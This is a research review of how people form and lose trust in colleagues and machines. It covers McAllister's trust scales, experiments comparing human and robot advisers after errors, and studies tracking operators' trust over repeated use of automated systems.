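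Legood and colleagues concluded that cognition-based and affect-based trust are too similar to count as distinct. The correlation between them does not prove this, because two measures can also rise and fall together when one causes the other, or when the same person fills in both at one sitting in a generous mood. McAllister's theory predicts a high correlation because it holds that one form grows out of the other. The two forms' similar links to other variables are better evidence, though not in every case. Affect-based trust in a leader had a correlation of 0.34 with helpfulness beyond the job description, against 0.23 for cognition-based trust. Legood and colleagues counted this as no difference because the margins of error overlapped, but two values can differ reliably when the overlap is as slight as it was here.

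People may need time to form two separate attitudes. In one study of new teams covered by the review, members' answers fitted a single factor three weeks after the team formed and two factors five weeks later. An experiment with negotiating students found that affect-based trust formed quickly and cognition-based trust built up step by step. This differs from McAllister's order of development, but the experiment used a different measure, so its results do not directly contradict his.

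### Colleagues who are reliable but uncaring

A survey can only measure the combinations of trust that its respondents already have. Gill, Vreeker-Williamson and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, created the uncommon combinations experimentally. In two of their three experiments, participants read about a fictional colleague who inspired high or low cognition-based trust and high or low affect-based trust. Two of the four combinations were mixed: a colleague might be competent but uncaring, or friendly but unreliable. The first experiment had 229 participants, all Canadian undergraduates. In the third experiment, participants described a real colleague.

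Participants then considered scenarios and reported how willing they would be to rely on the colleague's work and to disclose sensitive information to him. Gill and colleagues treat the two forms of trust as attitudes and willingness to rely or disclose as an intention, much as Lee and See did when they defined trust in automation. According to *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?*, a study of how people assess trustworthiness, some other researchers treat McAllister's two forms as beliefs about trustworthiness that come before any willingness to be vulnerable.

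High cognition-based trust made participants more willing to rely on the colleague, and high affect-based trust made them more willing to rely on him and to confide in him. In the mixed cases, cognition-based trust could mostly substitute for affect-based trust when participants decided whether to rely on the colleague, but not when they decided whether to confide in him.

Gill and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that disclosure is riskier and so needs a deeper kind of trust. A simpler explanation is that relying on a colleague risks a spoiled report, while disclosing something to them risks having a secret repeated. Competence makes the first harm much less likely but does very little to prevent the second, which depends more on whether the colleague cares about the person who confided in them.

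These experiments answer one part of Legood and colleagues' case. Participants relied on a competent but uncaring colleague without confiding in that colleague, which would not have happened if the two forms of trust were a single attitude. However, the experiments do not settle what affect-based trust is. A participant who reads that a fictional colleague cares about her learns a fact about the relationship, but may feel nothing towards the colleague. We would expect the same separate effects if the two scales measured beliefs about a person and beliefs about a relationship.

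Participants reported what they would do, without handing over real work or sharing a real secret. The mixed cases bear only indirectly on McAllister's claim that affect-based trust can outlast the cognition-based trust it grew from. They show how people respond to someone who is caring but unreliable at a single point in time, whereas the claim concerns someone who used to be reliable.

Most operators rely on their machines but have nothing to confide in them, as when a pilot lets the autopilot hold altitude. People who use software agents may do both. A manager who lets an agent pay her invoices may also give it her correspondence with suppliers. If the pattern found among colleagues also held for machines, a good record would be enough to make her delegate to the agent but not to make her confide in it. This is a guess, because Gill et al. studied only trust between colleagues.

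### Asking whether a machine cares

Researchers on human-computer interaction have adopted both cognition-based and affect-based trust, and the easiest way to adapt the questionnaire is to replace the colleague in each statement with a machine. The cognition scale still works fairly well after this change. A driver can judge a car's track record and say whether it makes her job harder, though "professionalism and dedication" don't apply naturally to a car.

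The affect scale loses more when adapted for machines, because McAllister defined affect-based trust as mutual. For the driving study *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) reworded the statement about both people feeling a loss to say that the driver would feel a loss if she could no longer use the agent. The new statement makes sense for a machine, but it describes attachment without any care in return, which a driver might also feel toward an ordinary object. Another of their statements kept the mutual form and said that both the agent and the driver had made a "considerable emotional investment" in their working relationship. A driver could disagree with it because she feels no bond or because she thinks robots don't invest emotionally in anything, and her score would be the same either way.

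McAllister's account of how people come to believe that a colleague cares about them also fits machines badly. In that account, a manager infers care from help that the colleague chose to give, that his role did not require and that nobody directly rewarded. Everything a robot does is in a sense part of its role, because its designers built it to behave that way. McAllister's reasoning would therefore not support a user who takes a robot's encouragement as a sign of concern for her.

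Some researchers have instead redefined affective trust. *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems* treats it as an evaluation that people form from earlier experience with a system and that lowers their sense of risk, and hypothesizes that it makes them more willing to rely on the system's output. This definition can easily apply to software, but it describes something closer to satisfaction or reassurance than to a bond, so a result about it would be weak evidence about affect-based trust in McAllister's sense.

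### A driving simulator and a talking robot

Zieger and colleagues studied how a driver's mood and an agent's reliability affect trust. They tested 48 college students in a simulator of a car with conditional automation. Before driving, each student spent 12 minutes writing about a happy memory, an angry memory or the events of the previous day (16 students per group). A small humanoid robot beside the driver then announced hazards and explained what the car was doing. Each student drove once with a robot whose information was always correct and once with a robot that got about one detail in three wrong, such as announcing rain when there was fog or placing an obstacle miles too far ahead.

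The evidence that happiness and high reliability together develop affective trust is much weaker than the title of their paper suggests. Neither mood, reliability, nor the combination of the two had a significant effect on the affect scale as a whole. Effects appeared on only two statements. Angry drivers gave the statement about loss an average of 1.29, against 2.40 for neutral drivers and 2.47 for happy ones, so anger lowered attachment but happiness hardly raised it. On the statement about emotional investment, happy drivers gave the reliable robot 2.91 and the unreliable one 2.28, while neutral drivers gave the reliable robot 1.70.

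Two such results could easily be due to chance. If Zieger and colleagues tested all eleven of McAllister's statements for effects of mood, reliability and the two combined, they ran 33 tests, and one or two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The writing task also may not have made the happy group happier. The group's average happiness rose from 3.93 to 4.40 after the task, too small a change to rule out chance, and stayed below the 4.56 that the neutral group had reported on arrival.

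The average scores are more informative. Affective trust averaged about 2.4 and cognitive trust about 4.6, a gap of more than two points, compared with 0.7 among McAllister's managers. Either the students felt little for a robot they had just met, or they thought the statements did not apply to it. The study also provides an unintended test of Legood and colleagues' argument. They would define affect-based trust as trust based on emotion and mood, even when the mood has an unrelated cause. Zieger and colleagues induced such moods, but even the anger task, which clearly made participants angry, did not shift the affect scale as a whole. A scale that measured feelings should have been more sensitive, although with 16 drivers in a group the study could have detected only a large effect.

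Cognitive trust was somewhat higher for the reliable robot (4.75 against 4.37), a difference of borderline significance. The drivers' willingness to follow the robot's instructions did not differ detectably. Mood had a clearer effect on attention than on trust. When the experimenters paused the simulation and asked what was happening on the road, happy drivers scored 52 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for angry drivers and 71 per cent for neutral ones.

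Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, varied the robot's behaviour. In earlier studies, a hidden person had often controlled the robot, which concealed the misheard words and delays that real users face. Heron and Lau's robot managed its own conversation throughout, and the researcher left the room.

Participants worked with the robot on two puzzles about a missing laboratory robot. In one, they had five minutes to pick a culprit from 24 suspects by asking yes-or-no questions that only their robot partner could answer. In the other, they had ten minutes to find the missing robot's location from technical logs. The robot partner did not know the location and could offer only general advice. For some participants, it gave short, factual replies. For others, it followed what Heron and Lau call a responsive policy. It looked for signs of hesitation or frustration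 in what the person said, offered encouragement and proposed next steps without being asked.

Participants who worked with the responsive robot gave higher ratings on a 21-item trust questionnaire afterwards, although they were not reliably more accurate on the puzzles. This difference in trust held when the robot could understand what they said, and shrank as communication got worse. Communication breakdowns also affected ratings of feelings and experience more than ratings of reliability. If that finding holds up, it is a practical reason to score the two separately for machines, even if they are closely related among colleagues, because a single total would hide the difference.

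Heron and Lau present the study as a pilot. The sample was modest, and assignment to the two versions of the robot was not fully random because some participants dropped out. The higher trust has at least two possible explanations. The encouragement may have made people trust a robot that was no more useful than the plain one, which would be a small case of overtrust. It may instead have made the work clearer and less frustrating, a real benefit that puzzle scores do not capture. The questionnaire measured only how much people trusted the robot, so its results fit either explanation.

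### What goes into a trust score

Automation researchers more often use scales that do not divide trust into two kinds. One of the best known is a checklist of twelve statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven are favourable, such as that the system is dependable or that the user is confident in it, and five are unfavourable, such as that the system is deceptive or that the user is wary of it. Researchers commonly reverse the scores on the unfavourable statements and combine all twelve into one score.

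The checklist shares some of the problems of the adapted affect scale. A user who denies that her navigation system is deceptive may think it is honest, or may think it has no intentions to conceal. Another statement is about how familiar she is with the system, but a user can know a system well and still distrust it.

Combining the answers into one score also assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. A driver who is confident in an automated car on motorways but wary of it in fog might agree strongly with statements of both trust and distrust. Another driver, who has barely used the car, might mark the middle of the scale throughout. The two would get similar totals, although the first driver's trust is specific and may be well calibrated, while the second has hardly formed an opinion. Scoring the two kinds of statement separately would show the difference.

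Statistical checks on a scale do not remove these problems. The usual check, Cronbach's alpha, is high when people answer related statements consistently. It was very good for both of McAllister's scales, 0.91 for cognition and 0.89 for affect, but Legood and colleagues' experts still could not agree on what the affect statements were about. Factor analysis can likewise show that statements form two groups, but not that either group is labelled correctly.

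Self-report is weakest as evidence of how closely people monitor, which is where research on supervising machines most needs evidence. McAllister planned to test whether managers monitor a colleague less when they trust him more. He asked them to rate statements about monitoring, such as whether they needed to keep a close eye on the colleague's work, and found the answers statistically indistinguishable from low cognition-based trust. He dropped the monitoring scale and left the hypothesis untested. A manager who says she doesn't need to check someone's work is, in effect, repeating that she trusts him. To find out whether operators who trust a system check it less, researchers have to record what the operators do.

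Questionnaires are better suited to comparing ratings of trust than to measuring trust from a single rating. If the same drivers rate the same car before and after it makes an error, most oddities of wording affect both ratings equally, so the change is informative even when neither rating is on its own. Comparisons between trust in people and trust in machines are harder to interpret, because the same statement may mean one thing about a colleague and another about a robot.

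## Experiments on initial trust in machines and in people

An experiment can avoid some of the weaknesses of a questionnaire by asking the same questions of groups that differ in only one respect. For example, a researcher might give everyone the same advice but tell half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that a computer did. If the two groups then rate the adviser differently, the difference is due to the label. Researchers have used such experiments to study why people trust a machine they have never seen working, and whether its first mistake reduces their trust more than the same mistake by a person would.

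### Judging a machine before using it

Suppose the operator who inspects bridges receives a drone she has never flown. Her initial judgement of its trustworthiness may depend on her general propensity to trust automation, what she has heard or read about the drone, its maker's reputation, and whether it looks sturdy or flimsy. If it resembles her old drone, she will probably expect the same strengths and faults.

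Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, studied how propensity and anxiety contribute to this first judgement. After a short demonstration of TIAGo, a humanoid household robot, participants rated their propensity to trust automation, their attitude towards robots, their anxiety at that moment and their trust in this robot. An operator then remotely steered the robot towards each participant twice, starting 3.7 metres away, and participants said "stop" when they began to feel uncomfortable.

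Among the 28 people in the final sample, propensity to trust correlated at 0.42 with trust before the first approach, and anxiety correlated at −0.59. The three measures fitted a statistical model in which people who tend to trust automation feel less anxious near an unfamiliar robot and therefore trust it more. But participants rated their anxiety and their trust at the same stage, so distrust of the robot could equally have made them anxious. The sample was also so small that a correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.69.

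The links with propensity and anxiety seemed to weaken once participants had seen the robot move. By the second approach, the correlation with trust was 0.20 for propensity and −0.31 for anxiety, and neither was statistically significant. But the correlation between trust and negative attitudes towards robots was −0.47 before the first approach and −0.57 after the second, so two uneventful approaches did not weaken it.

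Miller and colleagues also varied the robot's appearance by raising or lowering its torso and, for half of the participants, stretching out its arm. On the first approach, people stopped the tall robot at 47 centimetres on average and the short one at 23. Neither the robot's height nor its arm detectably changed how much people said they trusted it. An imposing machine may make people keep their distance without reducing their trust in it, although groups of 14 were small enough that only a large effect on trust would have been detectable. Everyone met the same model, so the experiment could not show how much the manufacturer's reputation matters.

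A name or a label can also suggest what an unfamiliar machine is like. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* used an online trust game, which measures trust by how much money a participant gives an opponent. Some participants learned that the opponent was a robot, some that it was an AI, and some got no description, but this made no significant difference to their trust. The opponent's name did make a significant difference, with participants trusting "jdrx894" more than "Michael". In earlier research, by contrast, people found a robot warmer and felt closer to it when it had a name familiar in their own country. Warmth may not be what people look for when money is at stake, or "jdrx894" may have looked like an ordinary user name.

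In the same game, participants who had used robots before and felt confident about using them gave less money to robot and AI opponents than participants without such experience did. This suggests that people may judge a new machine by analogy with machines they know, and that familiarity can make them more cautious.

### Swift trust in new teams

People also have to trust others who have no track record with them. In 1996, Meyerson and colleagues coined the term "swift trust" for the trust that forms between experts who do not know one another and come together for a particular task. An anaesthetist and a surgeon who first meet at an emergency operation must rely on each other within minutes, and they can do so partly because each knows what the other's profession requires.

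Neither swift trust nor an initial trustworthiness judgement rests on shared history. But swift trust belongs to a working relationship in which each person depends on the other and both have obligations. An initial judgement can be one-sided and made without any working relationship, as when the bridge operator judges a drone from its brochure.

In *Is This Even Relevant?*, Capiola, Fox and colleagues asked what people want to know about an unknown partner. Fifty online participants imagined monitoring the safety of a public venue with a stranger. They saw single facts about the stranger, such as "is reliable" or "is not reliable", and decided whether each was relevant. If it was, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to rely on the stranger, given that fact alone.

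Forty-eight participants considered both versions of the statement about reliability relevant. A reliable partner scored 6.24 on average and an unreliable one 1.61. Only 33 considered it relevant whether the partner looked out for others' interests, though those who did gave it nearly as much weight (5.93 against 2.00). This fits a proposal by Schoorman and colleagues that benevolence matters less early on, because people have had little chance to observe it. It also suggests that people start by asking whether a stranger will do the job, much as they do with a machine. However, the participants only imagined a partner and saw each fact in isolation, whereas a real newcomer may be both reliable and selfish.

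### Meeting errors early or late

First impressions could matter because people interpret later evidence in light of what they saw first. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* by showing people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. A highlighted region of each photograph supposedly explained the label. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. About half of each group had studied entomology at university for at least a year, while the rest knew little or nothing about it. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

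The order of the errors affected only the experts. Those who first saw correct labels began with high trust and lowered it when the errors started, and 21 of these 28 described this fall afterwards. Those who first saw wrong labels began with low trust and raised it only slightly. Eleven of these 27 wrote that they strongly distrusted the classifier throughout, and only eight noticed a rise in their trust. One expert saw that the labels had improved but considered the early mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

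Average trust was significantly lower among the experts who saw the classifier's errors first. If trust had simply followed the classifier's current accuracy, the two orders would have produced mirror-image curves with the same average. The two groups also gave different estimates of the classifier's overall accuracy, although they had seen the same 40 labels. But lasting distrust was not clearly a mistake, because the classifier got 21 of the 40 labels wrong, and a run of 19 correct labels after those errors is a poor reason to rely on it.

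Novices trusted the classifier about equally in both orders and overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices couldn't recognise its errors. A novice who mistakes a wrong label for a right one has not experienced an early failure, so the result does not show that novices are unaffected by first impressions. They might react much as the experts did if the early mistakes were obvious to anyone.

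Nourani and colleagues describe the experts' early trust in the accurate classifier as swift trust. "A favourable first impression" describes it better, since the classifier was not a teammate with a role and obligations.

### The expectation that machines do not err

The entomologists might have dismissed a human assistant just as quickly after 21 wrong labels in a row, but Nourani and colleagues did not include one for comparison. Dzindolet and colleagues compared automated and human aids in a visual detection task in the early 2000s. In that research they developed the idea of the perfect automation schema, the expectation that automation will be nearly error-free.

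This expectation could by itself raise initial trust in a machine and make that trust fall more sharply after an error. Suppose the bridge operator expects her new drone to find 99 of every 100 cracks and a new human inspector to find 85. Each then misses one of the first ten. Finding 90 per cent is slightly better than she expected of the inspector but well short of what she expected of the drone. Given those expectations, it would be rational for her to lower her opinion of the drone alone, as she would then do, even though the two have the same record.

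In 2007, Madhavan and Wiegmann extended the argument by proposing that people regard humans as adaptable and machines as fixed. An inspector who missed a crack may have been tired and can take more care tomorrow, but a drone that missed one seems likely to miss the next one like it because its programming has not changed. Later researchers predicted from this that an apology or a promise to improve would restore trust in a person more than in a machine.

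A 2016 experiment by de Visser and colleagues fits the original schema well. As *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarizes it, participants tried to predict the next number in a pattern with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. They trusted the computer most at first and followed its advice more. When the advice became less reliable, their trust in the computer fell faster than their trust in the avatar or the human.

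However, people with high expectations are not necessarily the ones who react harshly to errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a later questionnaire that measured two parts of the schema separately: the expectation that automation performs very well, and the all-or-none belief that it either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two were only weakly correlated, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after an error. An operator who expects a drone to find nearly every crack can therefore still tolerate a miss, while another who expects rather little of it may stop using it after one.

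### Replacing a person with a machine

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments that tested the schema. Participants assigned loans, examined X-rays or supervised a simulated chemical plant. Before each decision they received a recommendation, supposedly from a human, an AI or a decision support system, and half of them saw the adviser make an obvious mistake. In all three tasks, participants trusted the human more than either machine. The chemical plant result is the most surprising, because research on trust in automation began with process control.

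In a further experiment with simulated X-rays, Rieger and colleagues specified how skilled the human adviser was. Participants trusted a human expert most, an AI less and a human novice least, but forgave all three to the same extent after a failure. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues call this pattern an "imperfect automation schema", in which trust in AI falls after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way as trust in a human expert, but stays lower throughout (*Imperfect Automation Schema*).

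Bias is a different kind of failure from misreading an X-ray. Langer, König and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 121 people, mostly German psychology students, to play a hiring manager at an insurance company. In each of twelve rounds, either a colleague or an automated system proposed a shortlist of applicants, which the participant could accept or reject. In rounds five to eight, the shortlists contained mostly men, although the company had said it wanted diversity. Before round nine, participants received an apology and an assurance that the problem no longer existed.

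Participants initially trusted the colleague more than the system, which they considered less able but also less biased. When the biased shortlists appeared, trust in the colleague fell further than trust in the system. This is partly because trust in the system started lower and had less far to fall, but that can't be the whole explanation, because participants rated the colleague as less trustworthy than the system while the bias lasted. The apology then restored trust in the colleague more than trust in the system.

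Participants accepted shortlists from the colleague and the system at similar rates. They accepted 73 per cent of the colleague's shortlists before the bias, 27 per cent during it and 73 per cent after the apology. The figures for the system were 69, 28 and 69 per cent. Acceptance may not measure trust well in this task, because participants could see the applicants and judge each shortlist for themselves.

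Langer and colleagues also told about half of the participants that the adviser usually did good work but could make errors. This warning did not lower initial trust in the system, and trust later fell further among people who had received it. Their trust also recovered more after the apology. These results conflict with the idea that people are harsh on machines because they expect perfection, since the warning should then have lowered initial trust and reduced the later fall. Langer and colleagues suggest that people who had not been warned may have assumed that the system always works in the same way, so that neither a few biased lists nor an apology persuaded them that it had changed.

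The evidence for the warning's effects is weak. Langer and colleagues excluded 44 participants who misremembered whether they had received a warning, and another 30 who misremembered whether their adviser was a person or a system. When they included these participants, the effects mostly disappeared.

Most of these advisers existed only as text on a screen. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Guo (2026) had participants build block structures in a laboratory, guided by either a humanoid robot or a person secretly working with the experimenter. In the second of three rounds, the robot or person gave instructions that produced the wrong structure, then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

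Participants trusted the robot less at first, but the human's mistake caused the sharper fall in trust. Guo had expected the robot to lose more, in line with the schema. After the apology, trust in the robot returned to its starting level, while trust in the human recovered only partly. Participants also came to see the robot as more benevolent over the three rounds. Their willingness to rely on it did not rise as much, and in the last round the gap between human and robot on this measure widened again.

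### When the partner loses the participant's money

Air Force researchers in the United States designed a game to find out whether the reason for a failure matters. In Alarcon's account, a participant acts as a banker who lends between $1 and $7 of real money each round to a "runner". The runner, supposedly a human or a robot, collects boxes in a virtual maze and returns some of the proceeds. In fact the researchers had recorded the runner's behaviour in advance. In the third and fourth of five rounds, the runner returns only half of the loan. The loss is always the same size, but the runner's behaviour suggests one of three reasons for it:

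| Failure | What the banker sees |
|---|---|
| Ability | The runner bumps into buildings and searches areas with no boxes |
| Integrity | The runner collects as many boxes as before but breaks its promise about repayment |
| Benevolence | The runner collects mainly red boxes, which earn money for the runner alone |

When participants played in a laboratory, the robot's perceived trustworthiness fell further than the human's after failures of ability, as the schema predicts, and after failures of benevolence, which the schema had not originally covered. Failures of integrity had the same effect for both partners. Participants lent less after every kind of failure, and the reduction did not depend on whether the partner was a human or a robot.

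Alarcon suggests that the schema affects people's judgements only when they can see why a partner failed. When a runner keeps the money, the banker can't tell why. This explanation is plausible and fits an earlier experiment in which the partner sent back too little and participants judged human and robot partners similarly.

The results from the online version of the game are harder to reconcile with the schema. Participants saw the same kinds of failure, but on average they lost more trust in the human than in the robot. The report's summary states that people are biased against robots, which fits the laboratory results but not the online ones. Online participants who held all-or-none beliefs about automation did see the robot as much less benevolent after a failure, so the schema may describe some people well even where it does not describe the average participant. The 2022 comparison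 by Alarcon and colleagues used the same three kinds of failure and found no difference between human and robot partners after a breach of trust. Its participants took more risks with a robot than with a human as the game went on.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* held the failure constant and varied the explanation. A virtual human or a robot led participants along a route but failed to warn them of a hazard, which they then ran into. The partner explained either that it had not detected the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route to serve the mission. The first explanation restored participants' belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second restored only their belief in its ability. The results were again similar for humans and robots, so people seem to resent a deliberate risk whether a human or a machine takes it.

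### Why the results conflict

The experiments do not agree on who loses more trust after a failure:

| Experiment | Failure | Partner who lost more trust |
|---|---|---|
| de Visser and colleagues | Advice on number patterns became unreliable | Computer |
| Alarcon, in the laboratory | Runner lost money through poor play or selfishness | Robot |
| Alarcon, online | The same failures | Human |
| Guo | Teammate gave wrong building instructions | Human |
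| Langer and colleagues | Shortlists favoured men | Human |
| Rieger and colleagues | Advice on X-rays was wrong | No difference |
| *Trust violations due to error or choice* | Partner did not warn of a hazard | No difference |

Langer and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the task. Early research used tasks such as monitoring for alarms, which people think of as mechanical. Choosing employees requires judgement about individuals and fairness, which people doubt machines have. The doubt is stronger for moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." However, participants in a 2019 experiment by Sanders and colleagues were more likely to choose a robot than a human for bomb disposal. The task probably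 explains much of the variation in initial trust, but not all of it, since Rieger and colleagues' participants preferred a human even in the chemical plant.

Another explanation is that experiments often leave participants to guess how competent the adviser is. Someone who hears that "a human" examined an X-ray may well imagine a radiologist. That assumption matters, because in Rieger and colleagues' work the AI came out ahead of a novice but behind an expert. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants learned that a human and an algorithm were equally accurate, and 66 per cent then chose to delegate the decision to the algorithm. This suggests that people may prefer human advisers partly because they believe humans are better at the job, a belief that disappears once they have accuracy figures.

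The participants' own expertise may matter too. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a study in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice. Both radiologists and physicians from other fields ranked an AI's advice above a human expert's, whereas Rieger and colleagues' experiment found the reverse. The two results may concern different things, because the physicians could compare the advice with the image and were ranking its quality, while someone without medical training can do little except judge the source.

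The type of failure helps explain the results on bias. People readily assume that a colleague who shortlists only men intends to discriminate, but few would assume that of software. Langer and colleagues cite research in which discrimination by an algorithm provoked less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. But Guo's result needs another explanation, because the teammate in that study made an ordinary mistake about blocks.

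In several of the experiments, the partner whom people trusted more at first lost more trust later. This was the computer in de Visser and colleagues' experiment and the human in Guo's and in Langer and colleagues'. Part of the effect may be arithmetic. Suppose participants rate a human at 5.5 out of 7 and a robot at 4.5, and after the same mistake rate both at 3.5. Trust in the human has fallen twice as far, so participants have been harsher on the human if we compare the falls, but not if we compare the final ratings.

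Differences in initial trust cannot explain everything, since Rieger and colleagues' participants trusted the expert most but were no harsher on the expert after a failure. Experimenters could separate the effect of initial trust from the reaction to a mistake by first showing participants the same record for the human and the machine, so that trust starts at the same level, and then introducing the mistake.

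The original schema made one claim about expectations and another about forgiveness, and neither holds as a general rule in the later experiments. People expect a great deal of machines in some tasks and little in others. They do not consistently judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, even when they can see that the machine lacked the ability to do the job. The all-or-none belief has better support, because it predicted how individuals reacted to errors in more than one study. The idea that people regard machines as consistent also has better support, though it is more tentative. That idea implies that an apology from a robot would be less effective than one from a human, and Guo found no sign of this.

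Expectations may also have changed since Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments. People who have used software that makes obvious mistakes may no longer expect a new system to be flawless. Repeating the original detection task with participants today would help to show whether the difference comes from the task or from the people.

The differences are also mostly in reported trust rather than in how participants acted. In Langer and colleagues' hiring task and Alarcon's laboratory game, people gave humans and machines different ratings but accepted shortlists and lent money at similar rates. Xie and colleagues found the same in 2019, when participants flew simulated drone missions with a partner labelled "human" or "robot" that ran the same software in both cases. Participants reported more trust in the supposed human but behaved no differently towards it. An operator who says she would never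 again trust a drone that missed a crack may therefore still keep using it.

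## Experiments that follow trust over repeated use

An operator who uses the same machine every day sees it succeed often and fail occasionally, and each outcome gives her a reason to trust it a little more or less. Researchers study this by having people use one system for many trials, making it fail at chosen points, and repeatedly asking them to rate their trust in it. Some also record when people switch the automation off, to see whether their behavior changes when their ratings fall.

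### Learning to run a simulated plant

The best-known early experiments used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. Pumps send raw milk through a heater, and the operator can run the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers.

Muir and Moray varied how well a pump's controls and display worked. Operators' trust in the pump depended mainly on how competent they thought it was, and any sign of incompetence lowered their trust ratings, even an error that did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function but not to separate equipment. Otherwise, trust changed little with experience.

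Operators' trust ratings matched their behaviour in this plant. They used the automation they trusted, took over from the automation they distrusted, and monitored an automatic pump less when they trusted it more. Less monitoring saves effort, but the operator who trusts a pump most is then least likely to notice when it gets worse. An operator who has switched to manual control no longer sees how well the automatic controller would have done, so she has little reason to change her mind about it.

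*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment in which Lee and Moray followed trust through a longer series of trials. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater over three days, with 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped steeply after each fault.

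Trust remained lower after the fault ended. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation reporting four experiments with the plant, Lee (1992) found that the effects of both temporary and continuing faults spread over several trials. An operator's trust rating on a given trial therefore depends partly on earlier trials, so later researchers fitted such data with equations that include a memory term.

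Muir and Moray's finding that faith was the best early predictor of trust has not replicated well. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) followed the original procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failed replication in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020), a thesis with two experiments on the plant and one on a partly automated car, found that dependability predicted trust best throughout. Trust in these experiments rose with use, fell after faults and recovered when the machine kept working.

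The wording of the questions may explain part of the result. For Muir's question about dependability, operators say how far they can count on the machine to do its job, which is very close to saying whether they trust it. Other evidence still favours faith. Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, had 32 people dismantle car batteries with a virtual robot seen through a headset. While the robot worked well, faith correlated more strongly with trust than any other belief did after each of five batteries (0.78 to 0.89). These samples are too small (one of the thesis's experiments had twelve participants) to show with confidence which belief comes first.

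### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who switches off an automatic pump has to run it herself, so her decision should also depend on how well she thinks she can do that. Lee and Moray proposed that operators compare their trust in the controller with their confidence in their own manual skill, then use automatic control if trust is higher and manual control if confidence is higher.

Suppose an operator rates her trust in the pump controller at 6 out of 10 and her confidence in her own skill at 8. On this account, she runs the pump by hand because she trusts herself more. Then she lets a tank overflow, and her self-confidence falls to 5. She now switches to automatic control, although the controller works no better than before and her trust in it is still 6. A designer who saw only the log would wrongly conclude that her trust in the controller had risen.

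Lee's dissertation tested the idea with a statistical model of how operators' ratings and their use of automation changed together. Trust and self-confidence, combined with each operator's individual bias towards manual or automatic control, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. These figures are high for research on trust, but they include the individual biases, so trust and self-confidence alone must account for less. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results and showed that the biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation.

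In making this comparison, an operator can misjudge either the controller or her own skill. Even if she has an accurate view of the controller, she will choose badly if she overrates herself. Wisniewski and colleagues raised this objection to judging trust by calibration alone. Training an operator to run the pump by hand may also lead her to make less use of a controller that works better than she does.

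The rule treats ratings of trust and self-confidence as separate quantities. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues that measured people's unaided performance directly, participants' trust in an aid rose more when it was right about something they had got wrong themselves. Because people's confidence in a task is closely tied to how well they perform it, Yang and colleagues argue that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent.

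### Ratings after every trial

Most studies of trust in automation have measured it with a single questionnaire at the end. Two operators who give the same rating then may behave quite differently the next day if one has had a run of successes with the system and the other a recent failure. In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2018) objected that researchers had mostly treated trust as a steady state, and they followed it over time instead. Trust ratings rose when the automation succeeded and fell when it failed.

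The 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues shows most clearly how trust changes from one use to the next. Seventy-five people viewed 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then worked through 40 pairs, each with one picture they had seen and one they had not. For each pair, participants chose a picture from memory, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

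| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures moved trust about three times as far as successes. When participants chose correctly both before and after the recommendation, for example, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7. Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry with few failures. In one from 2012, Manzey and colleagues gave people one or two failures among 20 successes and saw trust decline sharply. Yang and colleagues showed that the asymmetry persists when the automation fails in as many as 12 of 40 trials.

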